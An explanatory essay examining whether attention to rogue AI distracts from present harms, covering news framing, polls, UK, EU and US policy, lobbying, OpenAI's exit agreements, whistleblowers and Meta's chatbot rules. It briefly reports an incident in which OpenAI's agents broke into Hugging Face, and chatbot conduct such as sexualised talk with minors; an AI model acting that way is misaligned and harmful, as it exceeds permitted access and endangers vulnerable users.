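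The two industry figures, 33% and 67%, don't show that executives doubled their influence, because one counts articles by their main sources and the other counts people quoted in a single newspaper. But the older figure is relevant to *Nature*'s complaint that doomsday talk narrows the range of people who are heard. Executives already had a large advantage over academics and officials in 2018, when nearly 60% of coverage was about products. Talk of extinction may have given them another reason to appear in the news, but it can't explain their earlier prominence.

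Journalists can quote an executive to hold him to account, so being quoted isn't always an advantage. When the OpenAI chief urged American senators to regulate AI in 2023, the Telegraph ran the headline "AI threatens ‘significant harm’, admits chatbot boss". The word "admits" makes him sound slightly guilty. But in the headline the threat comes from AI, and the head of the company building it appears mainly as a witness.

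### Who is shown as acting

*AnthroScore* (2024), which introduces a measure of how far a text treats technology as human, found that news headlines did so more than research paper abstracts, even when the comparison included only papers that news articles had cited. Typical verbs were "say", "beat" and "fool" in higher-scoring headlines, and "develop", "build" and "use" in lower-scoring ones. The last three verbs imply that somebody is developing or using the technology, even if the headline doesn't name them.

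*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes. People may talk about the car's poor judgement when the responsibility lies with its developers, the company or its operators. The review raises the possibility that companies escape blame this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Counting verbs can't measure that either, because a phrase like "ChatGPT fools examiners" treats the program as human even though nobody needs to escape blame.

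Newspapers can also overlook companies without treating AI as a person. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found that the press was more critical than the usual accounts of hype suggest, but it also found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability". If a technology will arrive whatever anyone does, there is little reason to ask why a particular company decided to release it.

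### Four common frames

Four frames recur in AI news: a machine running out of control, nations racing each other, a company launching a product, and a company doing something wrong. The studies above don't count all four, so the examples below show how the frames work, but not how common they are.

| Frame | Example | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway machine | "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" (Daily Mail, 2023) | The growing power of machines | Restrain the technology, or prepare for it |
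| Race between nations | "tech leaders capitalize on anti-China fervor in Washington" (The New York Times, 2024) | A foreign rival | Build faster and avoid rules that slow companies down |
| Product launch | "ChatGPT set for upgrade to turn words into video" (The Times, 2023) | Technical progress | Nothing to remedy, except perhaps the limits of the last version |
| Company wrongdoing | "OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach" (Axios, 2026) | Decisions by staff and managers | Investigate, sue or regulate the company |

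The Daily Mail's headline is about bots rising and AI threatening jobs. It doesn't mention employers, who would have to decide to replace their workers. A headline about firms planning to replace a quarter of their staff would describe much the same prospect, but would lead readers to think about redundancy pay and labour law.

The New York Times sentence in Barakat's sample reports executives' use of the race frame more than it adopts the frame itself. It adds that civil society groups and academics feared that talk of competition would hurt efforts to regulate potential harms, including lost jobs and disinformation. This is also a claim about distraction, but the distraction is competition with China rather than rogue AI. It may be the more plausible claim, since fear of losing a race gives legislators a reason to relax the rules, while fear of extinction gives them a reason to tighten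 them.

Real headlines often mix frames. The Independent's "Elon Musk to launch ‘TruthGPT’ after warning of danger of ‘annihilation’" combines a runaway machine story with a product launch. The danger is AI, and the apparent remedy is another AI built by the man giving the warning. The headline fits the motive claim well, although it can't show whether Musk was sincere.

The Telegraph's headline "Mayor threatens to sue after ChatGPT claims he was jailed for bribery" attributes the false claim to the chatbot. But nobody can sue a chatbot, so the threat implies a lawsuit against the company that made it. A headline that describes a machine as acting doesn't always hide the people who may have to pay.

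Some researchers divide AI narratives more simply into "strong" and "weak", a distinction that Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, takes from Bory and colleagues. Strong narratives depict AI as humanlike, superintelligent or powerful enough to transform or end the world. Weak narratives concern particular uses of AI in particular places. Tucker examined eight World Health Organization reports on future trends and found that strong narratives were rare. They appeared in introductions, where they made the subject seem urgent, while the rest of the reports covered poor data, bias and unequal access.

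These reports show that a dramatic opening can lead into a discussion of ordinary harms, although they aren't news coverage and the organisation had its own reasons for preferring manageable problems. A journalist could similarly use the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to write about how AI companies supervise their tests.

### What scholars think the dominant stories are

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories they thought dominated public discussion of AI. The scholars said these stories presented two extremes, in which AI either solves intractable problems or threatens people's jobs and lives. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the subject drew attention away from AI's opportunities and from critical and diverse voices. Several pointed out that science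 fiction often leaves out designers, programmers and operators, so the audience sees a contest between humans and a machine.

One scientist connected this with the ordinary bureaucratic excuse that the computer system won't allow something. The problem of people blaming software is therefore much older than rogue AI. An official who says the system rejected your application is using software to avoid responsibility, without having to claim that it has its own aims.

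However, the first dominant stories to emerge from the interviews were about surveillance and privacy. Participants mentioned films about data manipulation and the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. They also described large technology companies as the loudest storytellers, and thought the profit motive led these companies to oversell what AI could do. So even scholars who worried about the influence of *The Terminator* believed the public was already familiar with a story about corporate misconduct.

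Chubb and colleagues say they studied experts' perceptions, not the stories in circulation. The experts' impression that superintelligence dominated may reflect films more than newspapers, and may also reflect which stories annoyed them. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports a similar impression among technologists, many of whom complain privately that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". It argues, however, that coverage often helps the industry. People on opposite sides seem to notice the stories they dislike, which is a good reason to count stories rather than rely on impressions.

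### What people say worries them

The public's priorities look broadly similar to those in the news counts, judging by Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. When the researchers used factor analysis to find answers that rise and fall together, ratings of the two kinds of risk formed separate groups. Asking whether someone is "worried about AI" would therefore miss a distinction that people make.

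Surveys need to ask about trust in companies separately from worries about AI. A person may expect AI to take many jobs and still trust OpenAI to tell the truth about its safety tests, or think extinction absurd and trust no technology company. Questions about regulation also need to be specific, because someone who agrees that "AI should be regulated" may be thinking of students who cheat or criminals who make deepfakes. Asking whether companies should have to report failed safety tests comes much closer to measuring support for corporate accountability.

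A poll can show whether people who fear losing control of AI also want AI companies regulated only if it asks the same people both questions and reports how their answers combine. Suppose that 60% of a sample fear losing control of AI and 60% want stricter rules for AI companies. Those two percentages are consistent with anywhere from 20% to 60% of the sample holding both views. If the overlap is 20%, only a third of the fearful want stricter rules, while everyone else in the sample does, which is what we might expect if fear distracted people from the companies. If it is 60%, all of the fearful want stricter rules and nobody else does.

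Pollsters can measure how the July 2026 break-in changed public opinion only if they asked the same questions before and after it. A question about rogue agents written in August in response to the news has no earlier answers to compare with. Engagious's focus groups that summer can suggest how people discussed the incident, but not how much it changed their minds. To test the distraction claim, a survey would need to have asked about discrimination, deepfakes and trust in the companies, as well as loss of control, before anyone had heard of the break-in.

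### Why timing doesn't show that the news changed minds

Roe and Perkins say a logical next step would be to compare their findings with opinion polls. Even a close match wouldn't show what caused the public's worry. The number of headlines they collected rose from 38 in January 2023 to 195 in May. If public worry had risen over the same months, the headlines might have caused it, but so might people's own experience of ChatGPT. Millions were trying it, and a clerk who watched it write a passable letter could start thinking about her job without reading the news.

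Readers can also influence editors. Ryazanov and colleagues note that Google searches for AI surged immediately after ChatGPT's launch. Editors can see what people are searching for, so they may have published more about AI because their readers were already interested. The researchers do not claim that the launch caused the changes in language they found, or that the language changed anyone's opinion.

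It is also hard to tell whether coverage causes concern by comparing the audiences of different newspapers, because people choose newspapers that suit them and newspapers try to keep the readers they have. Right-leaning outlets mention existential risk somewhat more often, but if a poll found that their readers fear it more, the coverage might reflect that fear rather than cause it. Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk got its largest share of coverage in Europe and the Middle East and its smallest in Africa, but these regions differ in far more than their newspapers.

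When coverage comes before public concern, as it did in Zhu's model of competing issues, the concern is less likely to have caused the coverage, but a common cause could still explain both. People could have learned about the Hugging Face break-in from colleagues or OpenAI's own statements as well as from the news, so a fall in trust by late August might have resulted from the event itself, regardless of how newspapers described it.

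Experiments avoid these problems by deciding at random who reads what, but the ones described earlier tested only brief exposure. To study the effects of months of ordinary news, researchers could interview the same people repeatedly and record which stories they had seen. They could also look for AI incidents that coincided with an election or a natural disaster, and so got less coverage for reasons unrelated to their seriousness. If people worried less about discrimination after heavily covered incidents than after comparable ones that got little coverage, that would be much better evidence of distraction than two trends rising together.

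## Where laws, money and lobbying went

It is hard to find a government that dropped a protection against present harms to work on rogue AI. Britain came closest when it gave an institute for extreme risks far more money and prominence than it gave its own work on fairness. In the United States, protections against present harms and against rogue AI have mostly advanced together, and recently both have come under attack at the same time.

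### An early count

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald compiled the tally that Swoboda and colleagues relied on, because people on both sides were asserting their view without evidence. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to those who worry about extinction. He looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates and grants to their organisations. He also asked whether environmentalists have a similar dispute.

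On policy, he argued that talk of extinction had not crowded out present harms, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with them at length. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called the order "quite comprehensive". In the same month she had warned that playing up hypothetical dangers diverts money and legislators' attention from existing ones. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and electoral interference. Bills are easy to introduce, so this is weak evidence, but Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025. It requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, posted without consent.

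Interest in everything to do with AI rose after ChatGPT, so Grunewald had to account for this in the search data. He built a statistical model in which general interest in AI drives searches for existential risk and for each of 14 other topics, people and organisations. After accounting for general interest, he estimated how far interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in each of the 14.

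Grunewald couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for ten of the search terms. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose, while searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell. He mentions only copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, and it is a poor indicator because most copyright searches have nothing to do with AI. The fall for "AI ethics" was small, but it is some evidence against his conclusion because the term is close to the subject critics say has lost attention. All these effects were modest. The fall for copyright, 0.3 standard deviations, is like dropping about 12 places from the middle of a ranking of 100.

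The model also assumes that nothing else pushed both kinds of search up or down together, but a single Senate hearing could easily have done so. Grunewald himself says the model is not accurate. He also makes a simpler observation, that the advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it, but a hearing could have affected that too. These figures rule out a collapse of interest in present harms in 2023, but not a modest loss. For later years, the nearest substitute is the news count by Allaham and colleagues, which runs to October 2024 and puts discrimination ahead of existential risk.

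The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising the yearly amount by about two thirds. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on addressing present harms from AI, but they set no timetable. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the extinction statement.

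Grunewald was unconvinced by a popular argument on his own side, that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting people from habitat loss. He thought some environmentalists do complain about this, and that they are few only because most people who worry about the present effects of climate change also worry about the later ones. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and it is fair to ask whether concern about climate change has taken attention from it.

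### What governments have done since

Legislators and officials have done a good deal since Grunewald's count:

| Measure | Date | Risks addressed | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Both: bias, fraud and lost jobs, and tests of the most powerful models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Mainly extreme risks | Not a law |
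| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Mainly extreme risks | Now the AI Security Institute, with no focus on bias |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | Both: uses such as hiring and credit, and the most powerful general models | In force, but the EU delayed the high-risk duties in 2026 |
| California deepfake bills | September 2024 | Present harms | Governor Newsom signed them |
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Catastrophes caused by the largest models | Newsom vetoed it |
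| US Take It Down Act | May 2025 | Present harms | In force |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Catastrophes caused by the largest models | In force |
| California SB 243 | October 2025 | Present harms: companion chatbots | In force |

California offers the best test, because the same legislature and governor dealt with both kinds of risk. In 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophes and signed the bills on deepfakes, the opposite of what we would expect if the policy version were right. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Within two weeks he also signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The legislature had time for both laws, though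 it might have written a tougher chatbot law if it had not been working on SB 53.

In 2025, 27 states enacted 73 AI laws, according to Julie Guirado, who directs the Center for Humane Technology (Persuasion, 2026). The laws range from protecting children online to keeping a person involved in decisions about health care. Guirado is campaigning for stricter regulation, and her count doesn't measure how strong the laws are or whether anyone enforces them. Still, so much lawmaking two years later suggests that the warnings of 2023 did not use up legislators' interest in AI.

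Civil rights advocates and people worried about catastrophe both got something from Biden's executive order, and both lost when Trump revoked it. This suggests another reason to doubt that the two causes compete.

The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, including extra ones for models that might cause large-scale harm, had already started to apply in August 2025. Job applicants in Europe are therefore still waiting for protection under a law that already covers the most powerful models, and a critic could reasonably take this as a sign that lawmakers put large-scale risks ahead of everyday harms.

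The European Commission gave other reasons for the delay, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were late and that the rules were a burden on business. Officials don't always give their real reasons, but complaints about cost are enough to explain the delay without fear of extinction. The Act's history is also evidence against displacement. The Commission proposed the high-risk duties in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added such rules in 2023, when extinction was in the news. They softened the high-risk duties by allowing some exemptions, but kept them in the Act.

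### Britain's turn towards safety

The most official support for the claim that concern about rogue AI distracts policymakers comes from the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Its 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, called concerns about a global threat to human life exaggerated and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". After hearing from 41 expert witnesses, the committee concluded that the government was paying too much attention to a narrow view of high-stakes safety.

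The committee described how this happened during 2023. In the spring the government announced a taskforce with £100 million to build British expertise in large AI models. In July it disbanded the AI Council, a group of outside advisers, and in September the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By November it had hosted the summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. By Grunewald's count, three of the summit's four round tables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to such problems.

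One of the programmes the committee mentions is the ethics centre's £400,000 competition for ideas to make AI fairer. The institute's budget was a thousand times as large, but it covered all of the institute's costs for several years, and 87% of the first-year budget was capital spending. The government was also paying for university research and fellowships, and the committee accepted that these gave some support to the chief scientific adviser's view that its work had remained balanced.

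Most of the work that AI safety displaced was promoting AI rather than protecting people from it. The AI Council's job included promoting the growth and adoption of AI. The ethics centre's board was meant to find ways to maximise the benefits of data and AI. When the taskforce became the institute, its work on increasing the public sector's use of AI and strengthening British capabilities went back to the technology department. The committee did want more attention to near-term risks, but much of its advice was about computing power, start-ups and commercial opportunity. A larger budget for start-ups would not have done much for someone whose loan application a biased program had rejected.

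The committee also made a finding that seems more damaging, which is that the government was too slow in giving tools to the existing regulators it was relying on to apply its AI principles, including fairness. Those regulators deal with most present harms. Meanwhile, the taskforce went from an announcement to a well-funded institute in just over seven months. Displacement would look like this from the outside, but government departments can be slow for many other reasons. Showing that it was displacement would take evidence that ministers moved staff, money or time from the regulators to the institute.

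The committee still wanted the government to work on extreme risks. It distinguished existential risks from catastrophes that might kill more than 1,000 people in Britain, and said the lack of agreed warning signs for these catastrophes needed immediate attention. It thought relying on a few companies' voluntary commitments would be naive. The possible dangers it described included AI agents that move around the internet partly on their own and break into systems, though recent research suggested that such agents did not yet exist. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died, but the incident makes the institute's work look less like a distraction than it did in early 2024.

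In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). Computer Weekly reported that the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was among those alarmed.

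This case comes closer than any other in this record to a public body dropping a present harm for an extreme one, but it only partly fits. The institute kept fraud and child sexual abuse on its agenda, and both are present harms. Kyle explained the name by citing dangerous things people might do with AI, none of which involves an AI system escaping control. If anything displaced bias, it was crime and national security, so the government might have made the same choice without any concern about rogue AI.

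### Paid advisers in Washington

The American evidence for displacement is mainly about access. In October 2023, Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was using a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy has long been concerned with threats to human survival, and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

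The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Fortune (2023) slightly overstated this by calling it covert influence, since Horizon listed many of the placements on its website. However, a former chair of the congressional ethics office's board told Politico that the arrangement seemed designed to mask who was behind it.

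Open Philanthropy had also spent heavily on the think tanks that advise Washington:

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $97 million | By 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, a policy research organisation | $15.5 million | April and May 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | 2022 |
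| Open Philanthropy | First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Ford and MacArthur foundations | Three AI ethics groups in Grunewald's tally | $6.8 million | 2019 to 2023 |

RAND alone received more than twice as much in two months as the three ethics groups did from Ford and MacArthur in five years. Nearly two thirds of RAND's money was for biosecurity, and the ethics groups had other donors, so the real gap may be smaller. It is still large, and it probably affected who had time to brief senators. But the gap doesn't show that the ethics groups would otherwise have received the money, because Open Philanthropy was not one of their main supporters and Ford was giving them more each year.

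Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress has such a short attention span for technology that "we get one shot". By that reasoning, a law to license superintelligence would use up the chance to regulate biased software. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected the focus on existential danger to produce policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate". There is some evidence that warnings about this danger reached lawmakers. After a RAND researcher and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul".

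Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied steering anyone. Horizon said it didn't select fellows for their views on long-term risk or assign them to particular offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. The fellows' work varied. The one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

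The outcome does not suggest that the network had taken over Washington. Congress did not enact the licensing plan, and Guirado could still write in 2026 that the country had no meaningful federal regulation of AI. The one large federal measure of the period was Biden's executive order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, RAND's head claimed to have informed a White House action in 2023. If he meant the order, then the best-connected people in the network helped to shape a document that also covered present harms. A critic can answer that Congress used its one chance to regulate AI on catastrophic risk and passed nothing. But Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and people don't attribute that failure to concern about superintelligence.

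### What the companies lobbied for

If companies promoted fear of rogue AI to escape regulation, their lobbyists should have favoured rules about distant dangers and opposed rules about present ones. Sam Altman's support for licensing in 2023 fits that pattern fairly well. A licence would have cost OpenAI money, but it could also have kept out competitors that couldn't afford one. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, but Venkatasubramanian thought they would leave the leading companies further ahead.

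The companies did not agree with each other. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, warned the Lords committee against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, made a similar complaint about improbable risks, but for quite different reasons. Andreessen Horowitz stood to make money if governments accepted the argument.

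When companies wanted weaker rules, they usually played down the danger. In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023, three weeks after Altman signed the statement on extinction. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks. Anthropic criticised the first version but said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53.

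The largest fight since then has been over federal pre-emption, the use of national law to override state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of state rules, arguing that the burden would help China catch up. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December Trump issued an executive order against what he called excessive state regulation. Broad pre-emption would free the companies that want it from both state laws on rogue AI and state laws on chatbots for teenagers.

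Persuasion describes AI companies "pouring money into Super PACs", political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

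This is hard to reconcile with a simple form of the motive claim. If fear of catastrophe protected companies from regulation, OpenAI's president would have little reason to help pay for a campaign against a legislator who had acted on that fear. Companies have mostly argued against regulation by citing innovation, cost and China. A subtler version of the claim fits Anthropic better, since it may hope that safety rules will hurt less careful rivals more. But Anthropic has also supported rules that apply to itself, and its critics can't treat both its support for regulation and OpenAI's opposition as evidence of the same plot.

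The record does support accusing some executives of inconsistency. They have called AI a possible threat to human survival while they or their colleagues paid to defeat modest laws about it. Attention to rogue AI makes this inconsistency easier to notice.

### The comparison nobody can make

None of this evidence can show what Congress, Parliament or the European Union would have done if Hinton had stayed at Google and nobody had written the extinction statement. Biden's executive order might have gone further on bias. It might also have been shorter, or never have existed, because the alarm of 2023 was part of what made AI urgent for the White House. Testimony about catastrophe frightened Romney, a Republican, but nobody can know whether testimony about biased hiring software would have held his attention.

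Without concern about rogue AI, rules on present harms might have grown faster, but perhaps none of the £400 million for Britain's AI institute would have gone to work on fairness. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because those whose governments worry about extinction also differ from the rest in their industry, courts and politics.

More congressional offices presumably wanted a Horizon fellow than got one, so a researcher could still make a smaller comparison between offices that received a fellow and similar offices that were turned away. The researcher could count the bills, hearings and letters on bias, privacy and deepfakes that each office produced before and afterwards. If the offices with fellows cut back on those subjects while the others carried on, that would be evidence of displacement. In Britain, ministers' diaries and staffing records could show whether the officials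 who set up the AI Safety Institute had been working on fairness the month before.

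## How misconduct inside AI companies came to light

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away shares its departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle highly capable AI responsibly. His case suggests that fear of rogue AI does not always distract people from company misconduct. But people with quite different concerns, including reporters, copyright owners and bereaved parents, brought several other well-known cases to light.

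### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described an agreement that forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned as part of their pay and that were often worth millions of dollars.

Sam Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published documents that are hard to reconcile with his claim that he hadn't known. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days or lose the shares. In April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that held the equity, and those documents gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel it. Kwon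 told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses, but OpenAI didn't directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge.

OpenAI had also pressured former employees in less visible ways. It gave two of them seven days to sign long, complex papers. When one asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Another former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his shares but told him he would be shut out of tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, even though the equity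 was nearly useless to someone who wouldn't sign.

OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and said it would release former employees from their promises, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Gizmodo relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was releasing most former employees. So the central facts are undisputed, apart from which of OpenAI's leaders knew. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew of the company's practices. The filing supported a brief by 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then, Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

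### What moved the OpenAI whistleblowers

Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him explaining that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, software that can do anything a person can. He was both warning about a future technology and accusing the people in charge of a company, so it would make little sense to ask which concern distracted him from the other.

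His fear may also help explain why he was willing to lose the money. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake has an unusually strong reason to give up a fortune for the right to speak, stronger than that of an employee who knows that a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Most people who left OpenAI signed. The former employees gave Vox its documents anonymously, and at least some of them may have been thinking mainly of their shares.

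On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They listed risks including "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities", manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

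They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics through their equity.
2. Provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism by staff, while protecting trade secrets.
4. Accept that staff may publish confidential information about risks if other channels have failed.

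The letter is good evidence that people can fear catastrophe and be angry at companies at the same time. It doesn't show how much each signatory cared about each risk, since people often sign a shared text for different reasons. It also shows how few employees felt able to speak. Of the seven people who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at one of the two companies. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

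The next complaint was a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, dated 1 July 2024. In it, "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the commission to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The law firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), alleged that the contracts were illegal and kept staff from raising concerns about "AI safety and corporate accountability". OpenAI had announced its changes to the exit papers before the letter was sent, but the complaint also covered employment contracts, which bind current staff.

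It is plausible, but not established, that fear of catastrophe motivated these whistleblowers. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) wrote of "grave risks" to humanity. But the whistleblowers' letter, as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), refers only to risks from "the irresponsible deployment of AI", which could mean a runaway system or a carelessly deployed medical chatbot.

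The complaint was soon taken up by Senator Grassley, who was not known for worrying about superintelligence but had campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements in government for a decade. In a letter to Altman that August, he asked whether OpenAI had changed its contracts, how many employees had asked for permission to talk to federal authorities, and how many securities investigations the company had faced (Grassley, 2024). He also cited a Washington Post report in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its tests for catastrophic harm to meet a launch date for its GPT-4o model. Concern about catastrophic AI had led employees to describe a company cutting corners, and Grassley used their account to demand the company's records.

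### Meta's chatbot rules

The best-documented case of misconduct towards children came to light through a journalist and has no visible connection with fear of rogue AI. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Horwitz published the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages in which Meta told its staff and contractors what chatbot behaviour was acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to produce false medical information and write an argument that black people are less intelligent than white people.

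Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. A chatbot that followed them was therefore doing what the company allowed rather than going rogue. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages on romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, but admitted that Meta had enforced its policy inconsistently. Meta declined to share the revised document and did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged.

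Horwitz doesn't say who gave him the document, so the leaker's motives are unknown. Others had raised the problem earlier. Common Dreams reports that ParentsTogether Action, a parents' group, warned in April 2025 about Meta's chatbots engaging in sexual role play with teenagers, which The Wall Street Journal had already reported. It also quotes Horwitz's finding that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious in launching digital companions, according to people familiar with the meetings. Senator Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in 2023, complained that Meta revised its rules only after Reuters made them public.

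Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham later won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes an investigation into fraudulent advertising. Internal documents showed that Meta was putting so much into virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers and merely "keep the lights on". Spending on new products had displaced the work on fraud, which could happen without anyone at Meta fearing AI. Stone said that the company had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam advertising.

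### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. According to Fortune (2026), he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, and his family and others who sued alleged negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and a defective product.

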